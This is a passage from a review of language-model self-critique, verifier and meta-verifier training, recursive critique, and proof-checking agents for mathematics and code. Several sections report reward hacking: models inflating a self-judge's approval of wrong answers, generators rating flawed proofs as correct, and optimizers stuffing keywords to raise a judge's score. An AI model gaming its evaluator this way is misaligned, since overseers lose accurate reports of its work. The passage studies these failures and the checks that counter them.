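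If the bonus has size α, two right answers receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a right one receives 1 + α. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α above 1, so a model could increase its reward by learning to get its first answer wrong and then correct it. First answers were right 60.0% of the time both with the bonus and without it, so there is no sign that this happened.

They also compared review with voting, using 32 solutions per problem in both cases. Voting among independent attempts added 7.4 points, while voting among 16 attempts that the model had reviewed once each added 10.5.

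### Practising on criticism

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) returned to imitation in *Double-Checker*, but with better examples. They told large models whether each practice solution had the right final answer, then had them critique the solution. If the solution was wrong, a large model revised it, and the researchers kept the example only if the new answer matched the answer key. They trained two smaller reasoning models on 1,730 examples, including some ordinary solutions without critiques. After training, each model critiques a summary of its latest solution and stops when it judges the answer correct in its critique, or after a fixed number of rounds.

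Across five benchmarks, the average score rose from 51.1% to 61.9% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.3% to 75.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training on the same problems without critiques gave averages of 53.9% and 71.6%. The abstract reports a gain of up to 18.2 points on the AIME mathematics competition, but the largest AIME gain in the results table is 14.2. The AIME 2024 results show the effect on first answers separately from the effect of review.

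| Stage | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.7% | 72.1% |
| After training, first answer | 57.3% | 77.7% |
| After training and review | 66.4% | 79.8% |

Almost all of the small model's gain came from review, while most of the large model's gain appeared in its first answers. The small model's score on GPQA, the science test, rose from 20.7% to 44.4%. But it started below chance, as in the study by Tie and colleagues, so part of that gain probably has little to do with criticism.

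In Liu and colleagues' theory, any drift towards the truth comes from the quality of critique. They also trained models to critique well. In the version that worked best, the model solves a problem eight times. It then reads two of its solutions, one with its most common answer and one with its second most common, and writes new answers. Every answer from either stage earns +1 if it matches the answer key and −1 if it doesn't.

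After one round of debate, five copies of Qwen3-8B trained through debate averaged 61.6% accuracy on four mathematics tests, compared with 53.6% for copies trained in the usual way. Compared with a vote on the copies' first answers, debate was 0.6 points less accurate for the usual copies and 4.9 points more accurate for the debate-trained ones, although debate used ten answers and the vote only five. Debate training generated about twice as many practice answers per problem as the usual training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice. With more rounds of debate, accuracy rose at first and then fell on three of the four tests.

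Another option is to reward a critique for improving the next draft. Betz (2025), in *Argunauts Training Phase III*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reconstruct the arguments in a text. About forty automatic checks test whether the reconstruction has the right format, its conclusions follow logically and its parts fit together. When all of the model's first attempts fail, it writes feedback as a teacher would for a student, and then revises. Training favours the feedback that leads to better revisions.

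The model learned some tasks that it could not do at all before, such as writing arguments in formal logic, but it never mastered the hardest combined tasks. The gains also did not carry over to conversation. When Betz gave it a text arguing that school uniforms deter crime, it replied that the text contained no argument to map. The checks test only logic, so "Any number that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide is prime; 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91; so 91 is prime" would pass the validity check even though its first premise is false.

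### A verifier, and a check on the verifier

A correct final answer can rest on bad reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check against an answer key. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore began by training a verifier. Mathematicians scored model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier writes an analysis of a proof and then gives a score. Its reward is 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

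With this reward, a verifier that gives a flawed proof the right score earns full reward even if it invented every flaw it lists. To prevent this, mathematicians also scored the analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss in the accuracy of the proof scores. However, the meta-verifier also measured this quality, so some of the rise may reflect its scoring biases.

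Next, they used the verifier to train a proof generator. When they asked a generator to write a proof and assess it in the same reply, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The reward therefore weights the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. The table shows the maximum reward a reply can receive.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Highest possible reward |
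|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

For any given proof, a reply scores higher if it admits the flaws than if it hides them. But the left-hand column contains the verifier's opinion, so a reply can still score 1.00 if the verifier and the self-assessment both miss a flaw in the proof.

As the proofs grew harder, human scoring became too slow, so Shao and colleagues automated it in the last two rounds of training. The verifier analyses each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier votes on whether the reported flaws are real. If enough analyses with confirmed flaws agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, the proof receives 1, and the training data treats it as correct. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

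The safety of that step depends on why a verifier misses flaws. On the hardest problems, the finished system refines a pool of proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one proof passes 64 separate checks. If each check has a 90% chance of missing a flaw, and the checks are independent, the chance that all 64 miss it is only 0.1%. If each has a 99% chance of missing it, that rises to 53%. Repeated checks therefore protect well against careless reading, but they don't help with flaws the model can never see.

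On competition problems, blind spots seem to have been rare. Mathematicians graded the system's best proofs and gave full marks on five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition, the system scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and in the other proofs the model usually identified real faults. This is some of the best evidence that a model's review of its own work can be accurate, but it covers a small number of problems in a field where experts agree on what counts as a proof. Training the verifier also required expert scores.

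### Criticising the criticism

The meta-verifier relies on the idea that checking a criticism is easier than finding one. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this is true and whether it also holds at the next level up. In the procedure, a critic reads two answers to a question, explains which reasoning is sound and gives an answer. A second-level critic reads the two answers and two of these critiques, then gives an answer. A third-level critic also reads two second-level critiques.

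In the first experiment, 32 graduates filled every role on five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each. The last column gives the better result of two votes, one among five answers and one among three critiques. Each vote takes about as much effort as a second-level critique.

| Test | Answer | Critique | Second-level critique | Best vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 58.1% | 60.9% | 60.8% |
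| Mathematics | 66.3% | 82.5% | 90.6% | 86.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 78.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 75.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Civil service exam | 69.7% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 84.9% |

Accuracy rose at both steps on every test, as the hypothesis predicts. The comparison with voting is less impressive, since second-level critique beat the best vote by four points on mathematics but by no more than one question in 64 on any other test. Wen and colleagues tried third-level critique on English and mathematics, where it raised accuracy further, to 67.2% and 93.8% respectively, about two to four points above the best votes.

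In the second experiment, the same people reviewed answers and critiques written by Qwen2.5 models. The questions were harder, and the models did better on them than the people did alone.

| Test and model | Person alone | Critique | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, 72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
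| English, 72B | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading the models' work helped people a great deal, and in six of eight comparisons they were more accurate than the model writing a critique at the same level. But none of the four settings showed a rise in accuracy at every step, and in three, accuracy fell at the third level. Some of these changes amount to only one or two questions. A bigger concern is that Wen and colleagues left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. An overseer most needs help with those the model always gets wrong, because its answers give no sign of the correct one.

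The third experiment used models in every role, and across whole datasets critique at any level brought little or no improvement over the first answers. Some scores rose on the harder questions. Qwen2.5-14B, for example, went from 31.7% to 35.9% on mathematics over three levels of critique. But Wen and colleagues chose these questions because the first answers had scored badly, which would make later stages look better even if critique did nothing.

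They also sorted the cases by how many of the two answers the critic read were right. Qwen's critique was right 98.4% of the time when both answers were right, 55.5% when only one was, which is close to a coin toss, and 1.1% when both were wrong. At the third level, the figures were 52.3% with one right answer and 1.3% with none. The higher levels mostly repeated whatever their inputs agreed on.

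If each level had to attack the level below, the last critique would decide the verdict, as it did when a critic had to find a new flaw in every round. Wen and colleagues avoid this by letting every critic accept either side or reject both. But nothing checks the last critic, so the chain is only as accurate as that critic's answers. Adding a level helps only if the new critic's task is easier than the previous critic's.

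In the automatic scoring procedure, the meta-verifier examines only reported flaws, so it can reject an objection but cannot add one. This protects correct proofs from invented objections but does nothing about missed flaws. If the meta-verifier rejects a real flaw, it restores a bad proof, just as the false reply restores the claim that 91 is prime.

### Learning to satisfy the judge

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Gemma-3-12B was trained on school mathematics problems with its own approval as the only reward. It judged its answers without an answer key. In three of five training runs, the judge's approval rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share of correct answers did not change significantly. The judge accepted 54% of wrong answers before training and 75% to 82% afterwards. The other two runs showed no such inflation.

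The remedy in that study was to make the judge solve the problem before seeing the answer. On the outputs of models that had learned to fool the judge, Qwen3-4B accepted 62% to 64% of wrong answers if it read them first, and at most 1% if it had already committed to its own solution. Basing rewards on this method prevented the inflation in all three runs that used it. However, the judge must be able to solve the problem. If it makes the same mistake as the answer, it will accept the answer. The method also partly replaces criticism with a second attempt, so it helps little with problems that a model can check but not solve.

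Models exploit some judges more than others. *SeekJudge* (2026) studies agents that operate computer programs, and evaluates each practice attempt with both the judge that sets the reward and a rule-based check. Over 75 training steps, the rule-based check did not confirm 25.0 points of the rise in success measured by one judge. For two other judges, the unconfirmed part was 4.2 and 2.9 points.

The same problem can arise without any change to the model's weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer rewrote an agent's prompt to raise its score from a judge model. The judge heavily weighted certain keywords, so the optimizer produced a prompt that made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate full of them. This raised the score but added nothing to the explanations. The judge had agreed exactly with human labels on 80% of the 15 cases used to tune it,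 but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

Where no rule-based check exists, a second judge can at least provide a warning that the model is exploiting the first. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the gap between the scores of the judge that sets the reward and those of a stronger judge from a different model family. The warning sign is a gap that widens during training, so a constant bias in either judge does not matter. The stronger judge can also be wrong, however, and the gap will not widen if the model finds a style that raises both judges' scores equally.

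### Principles in place of an answer key

All the methods that measured correctness used a reference, such as an answer key, a test or an expert's score. Questions about how a model ought to behave often have no comparable reference. Bai and colleagues used written principles instead. They first trained a model on the revised responses. In a second phase, a model read pairs of responses and picked the better one in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. They trained a separate preference model on these choices, and it then supplied the reward.

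This method removed human labels for harmfulness but kept about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. The other outside signals were the principles, which the researchers wrote in a fairly ad hoc way, and crowdworkers' comparisons of the finished models. The crowdworkers found the new models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. Small models produced less harmful revisions if they criticised the draft first, but skipping the critique made no noticeable difference for large models.

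With too much training, the models learned to satisfy the preference model and became overly harsh, or added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and used all 16 to make the scores more robust. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it was nearly always close to certain. Restricting its probabilities to between 40% and 60% gave each judgement less weight and improved the results.

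Later work has mostly changed where the principles come from. Anthropic has used the method in its Claude models, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes OpenAI's deliberative alignment as applying similar feedback to reasoning models. *Statutory AI* (2026) replaces the principles with articles of a penal code. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) reports that developers in Switzerland aligned the Apertus model with principles based on Swiss constitutional values. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a participatory process for writing and revising the principles, using Denmark as an example. These approaches give the principles a better claim to authority than a researcher's private list, but they do not test whether a particular judgement made under the principles is right.

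The prompts in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) require the critic to identify problems with an answer "relative to this principle", and they allow the reviser to use only that critique. This kind of loop can bring an answer into line with a principle, but it includes no check on whether the principle is a good one or applies to the case.

Suppose one principle is to respect adults' choices and another is to protect people from harm, and a user asks for help planning a dangerous solo climb. A critique based on the first principle may remove warnings that a critique based on the second would restore. If the loop draws a principle at random each round, the final text depends on which principle is drawn last. Bai and colleagues largely avoided such conflicts because their 16 principles all concerned harmlessness and many were quite similar. With a broader list, two runs could produce opposite answers,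 each consistent with the principle applied last.

A model may not even criticise its answers by the principles it is given. *Reflect* (2026) used Madaan and colleagues' loop with a new set of principles, and the model sometimes applied values it probably already had from earlier training, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The prompts had to be rewritten to refer to the new principles. When a loop settles on an answer to a value question, that answer may therefore reflect the model's earlier training rather than the principles the developer supplied.

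Some parts of a value question have checkable answers. Whether the climb is usually fatal in winter is a factual question, and an outside check could correct the model on it. An answer key cannot settle how much risk an adult may choose to take, and training the model on its own verdicts would make its answers more consistent without showing that they were right.

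## Critique loops in working systems

Self-critique loops are now part of systems that find correct proofs of open research problems. In nearly every case, people or a proof checker had to confirm that the proofs were correct. When mathematicians checked the answers that a loop had accepted by itself, the number wrong ranged from 0 out of 17 to 137 out of 200.

### Five passes in a row

In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) built a loop for the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same model writes, critiques and revises each proof. It first writes a proof and reviews it once, mainly to get a second reasoning budget. Acting as critic, it then checks the proof step by step and lists critical errors, which break the argument, and gaps in justification. An optional step removes false objections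 from the list. The model then corrects the proof and checks it again. The loop accepts a proof only if it passes the critic's check five times out of five.

Huang and Yang turned off web search, code and all other tools, so nothing outside the model could correct a proof before people read it. The loop solved five of the six problems with each of three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5). When the evaluation project MathArena had the same models write 32 solutions per problem and pick the best, they scored between 21% and 38%. Not all of that gap is due to criticism, because one run of the loop can take around 20 rounds and a hard problem may need many runs.

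Huang and Yang found that their critic seldom missed critical errors, but they didn't measure how often. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of the loop on 30 harder problems. On 28 of them, the loop produced a proof that its own critic gave full marks five times, but most of these proofs were completely wrong, according to a grader that had the reference solutions. Human experts gave the loop 24% of the available marks.

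The five-pass rule is weaker than it looks because the loop applies it to many drafts. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model, so every draft is wrong, and each check has an independent 50% chance of missing the flaw. Each draft then has only a 3% chance of passing five checks, but if the loop tries 100 drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 96%.

Dang and colleagues trace the false acceptances to a loophole in the critic's prompt. One possible explanation is that the prompts allow the generator to offer a partial result if it can't solve the problem, and tell the critic mainly to check that every step follows. A careful proof that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 91 would pass that check without settling whether 91 is prime.

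They call the general problem a *cognitive well*, in which the loop settles on a wrong proof that both generator and critic consider basically correct. They attribute this to each revision answering the critic's last complaints, which makes the proof more likely to satisfy the critic even if the central idea is wrong. Their remedy is to take a doubtful claim out of the proof and give it to fresh copies of the model, some of which try to prove it while others try to prove its negation. A critic reading a long proof might excuse "7 × 13 = 93" as a slip, but a copy that sees only that equation would probably refute it.

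With this method, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86% on the same 30 problems, compared with 24% for a single answer. The comparison doesn't control for the amount of compute used, and the loop includes other changes, so it can't show how much the fresh copies contributed. An automatic grader with reference solutions assigned these scores after the loop had finished.

### Aletheia's accepted answers

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) introduces Aletheia, a Google DeepMind mathematics agent with separate generator, verifier and reviser roles. According to *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026), Aletheia outputs solutions the verifier judges correct, sends those needing minor fixes to the reviser, and returns to the generator to start again when a solution is critically flawed. It can also report that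 it has failed. Its web searches bring some outside information into the loop, but the verdict is still a model's judgement.

In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Its verifier passed 212 answers. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports how human mathematicians graded the 200 of these that they could clearly mark right or wrong.

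| Human verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left four new results.

The verifier may still have been useful even though more than two thirds of the accepted answers were flawed. Leaving out 12 ambiguous answers, Aletheia returned no technically correct solution for 625 problems. It returned a flawed solution for 137 of these (22%) and none for the rest. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones because right ones were so rare to begin with. A developer who moves such a loop from easy problems to hard ones should therefore expect a smaller share of the accepted answers to be correct, even if the critic is just as good. Nobody graded the answers the verifier rejected, so the number of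 false rejections is unknown.

Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own research whose solutions were not yet public. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that two versions of the agent each answered the same six questions and returned nothing on the other four. Experts judged four of one version's answers correct and five of the other's. The headline result of six solved problems counts only the better answer to each question, as chosen by people.

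The seventh problem took about ten times as much computing as the agent had ever used before, partly because the verifier required more rounds. One version produced a correct proof, but the other's proof assumed a finiteness condition without establishing it. In a final review, another model call rated the flawed proof fixable, revised it and accepted it.

Human experts provide an outside check, but they don't always reach the same verdict. On the eighth problem, five of seven experts accepted the proof and two wanted more detail. They agreed about the mathematics but differed on how much a proof may leave to the reader.

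### More specific checks

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the best published record for a critic working in ordinary language. Seven experts or expert groups supplied 18 open research projects, and the system solved five without human guidance. In runs with GPT-5.5, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts upheld all 17.

With only 17 cases, the true rate of false acceptance could be as high as 16% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The real uncertainty is larger, because several of the accepted proofs probably came from the same project. An and colleagues do not say how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

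The verifier works in two stages. The first compares what the proof establishes with the original question word by word, and any difference counts as a failure. This should close the loophole that let partial results through. The first stage also looks up every cited theorem in its source, which adds an outside check to the loop. The second stage then examines the logic line by line. If a proof fails, another agent decides whether to revise the proof, revise the plan behind it or start again, with a limit on each.

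In early trials, An and colleagues had one model write and check proofs in separate calls, and it often missed subtle flaws in its own work. They concluded that the critic should be more independent. However, GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs in the runs that produced the perfect record. The more specific instructions probably explain much of this success, as they did in the planning experiments by Bohnet and colleagues.

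Two of the solved problems also suggest what the plan contributes. All ten single attempts by GPT-5.5 Pro, five on each problem, left out essential steps. A simpler loop of proving and checking also failed, because the model kept switching strategy whenever a step was hard. It succeeded once a separate agent set the plan in advance. Two problems are too few for a general conclusion, but the failure resembles the oscillation in the drafting experiments, except that the model switched between whole strategies rather than sentences.

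In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran a looser loop on a much larger scale. A prover writes arguments, a verifier decides what to add to a shared set of notes, and the next round starts from those notes. The agents have no tools. Each run lasts two or four rounds regardless of the verifier's assessment, so a run can finish without solving anything. The loop could also entrench errors. Zámečník and colleagues warn that a wrong lemma can enter the notes and that later agents may repeat it "with increasing confidence".

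From about 3,800 open problems, the system produced 485 promising answers, and the researchers estimate that about 214 of these are solutions. The estimate rests partly on assessments by language models. For one collection, from a leading theoretical computer science conference, the researchers count only four results that they had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors confirmed. For two of these, the authors reviewed only the main idea. The researchers did not compare the loop with asking the same models directly.

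### Proof checkers

The proof language Lean offers a stricter outside check. A person or model writes the proof as code, and a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed rules. Unlike a language model's critique, the kernel's result does not depend on how confidently an argument is worded.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that uses both kinds of check. A generator and a verifier exchange drafts in ordinary language until the verifier passes one. A second agent then translates the draft into Lean and fills any gaps it finds. The verifier's approval only starts the translation, so a false acceptance wastes effort but can't by itself produce a false theorem. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026), Gemini wrote the original proof, Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of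 Lean, and the kernel made the final check.

The most famous example is the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down when the motion starts smoothly. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that its agents had proved the equations can break down under a smooth outside force. The successful group had about 10,000 agents, and the proof came 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Anyone can run the Lean check, as The Next Web pointed out in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, so mathematicians did not have to rely on the company's word or the agents' own reviews.

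According to Scientific American, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge also used Lean to verify their AI-assisted proof about the related Euler equations. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that quite a few other conjectures recently settled with AI have come with Lean proofs.

The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a system of communicating agents can reach a correct answer to a very hard question. It is weak evidence about self-critique, because OpenAI describes no separate critics or revisers and gives no count of rejected drafts. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. After a smaller group solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. A stronger model, the number of attempts, or the staff's steering could each explain much of the success.

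Two practices resemble the second phase of the ideal argument game, in which the players try to defend the arguments they have rejected. OpenAI told some groups to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. Similarly, Luong and Mirrokni recommend asking a model for a proof or a refutation at the same time, to counter confirmation bias.

A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question. All 50 of Aletheia's technically correct but unintended answers could in principle have passed Lean. The risk is smaller for the Navier–Stokes problem, because its official description spells out the statements whose proof would count as a solution. Lean also covers only a tiny part of the research literature, so a model that needs a recent theorem may have to formalise it first.

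Published successes also give little idea of how often these systems fail. An and colleagues withhold details of some failures because mathematicians are still working on the problems. Zámečník and colleagues did not systematically review the answers their screening passed over. OpenAI started its agents on every open Millennium Prize problem and announced a solution to one. Feng, Trinh and colleagues published their full tally for the Erdős problems on the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao. They point out that claims about AI speeding up science often leave out the time people spend checking wrong answers.

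### Running the code

In software, tests serve the same purpose as the proof checker. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for better programs by running candidates and scoring the results, much like the loop that Hammar and colleagues built.

Like an answer key, tests can make self-review look more useful than it is, even if they sometimes pass a wrong program. Suppose each attempt at a program has a 30% chance of being right, whether or not the model criticised the previous one, and the tests pass every right program and 10% of wrong ones. Then 30% of attempts are right and pass, and 7% are wrong and pass, so a loop that retries until the tests pass will end with a right program 81% of the time (30/37). The whole rise from 30% comes from the tests and the retries. To measure what criticism adds, an experiment would have to compare this loop with one that retries without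 criticism and one that criticises without running tests.

Some of the earlier experiments supply parts of that comparison. Kumar and colleagues trained a model that improved its programs by reviewing them without tests, so self-review can help on its own. In Bohnet and colleagues' planning tasks, which are rather like short programs, an exact checker did better than self-critique. Neither result shows how much criticism adds once tests are available. Jiang and colleagues also found that models often fail to act on their errors even when given an exact list of them.

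A test suite also covers only the cases that someone thought to include. If one model writes both the program and the tests, it may misread the request in the same way twice, and the program will pass.

### Exactly three flaws

Business writing and advice rarely come with a test or a proof checker. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tried several ways to make GPT-5 more reliable for industrial work at Trane Technologies. Their first method sent the model the same prompt repeatedly until it rated two consecutive answers at least 85% similar or had written five answers. The task was to plan a software project that would collect sensor data.

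This stopping rule had the same weakness as the similarity rules in the drafting experiments. Two plans could count as similar even when one left out a major piece of work that the other included, and similar plans could both leave out the same thing. Freeman and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a single pass of self-critique, in which the model writes a draft, names exactly three flaws, and revises. They fixed the number so that the model could not reply that everything was fine.

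In each trial, GPT-5 also judged whether the method's answer was better than a plain one. The last row of the table shows a different method, which added equipment descriptions to a question about a faulty cooling system.

| Method | Trials | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat until two answers are similar | 100 | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Name three flaws and revise | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
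| Add equipment data to the prompt | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Winning ten out of ten trials is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method that won 75% of the time would still win ten in a row about 6% of the time. Every trial of both methods also used the same task.

The 75% is puzzling because it comes from comparing the first method's last answer with its first, and as described, both come from the same prompt with no criticism in between. When the loop stops after two answers, there is no reason to expect either to be better. Longer runs might favour more typical answers, but that hardly seems enough to produce 75 wins against 7 losses. The judge or some detail of the set-up may have favoured the later answer, and a comparison of two plain answers would have tested this.

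Freeman and colleagues also note that the model has no external truth to check its draft against, so the three flaws may be matters of style, and that a judge from the same model may prefer longer or more familiar-looking answers. The fixed number of flaws is another problem, because the model has to invent two if a draft has only one and will leave two in place if it has five. The invented flaws can do only limited damage, since there is just one round of critique.

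The equipment data is the only outside information in the table, and the model receives it before writing anything. The data included, for example, what a component did and which readings indicated a fault, so an engineer could trace the diagnosis back to the records. A person who reviewed 20 of those trials agreed that the answers had become more useful, but described the judge as more lenient about wordiness than an engineer would be. Freeman and colleagues report no human review of this kind for the three-flaw method.
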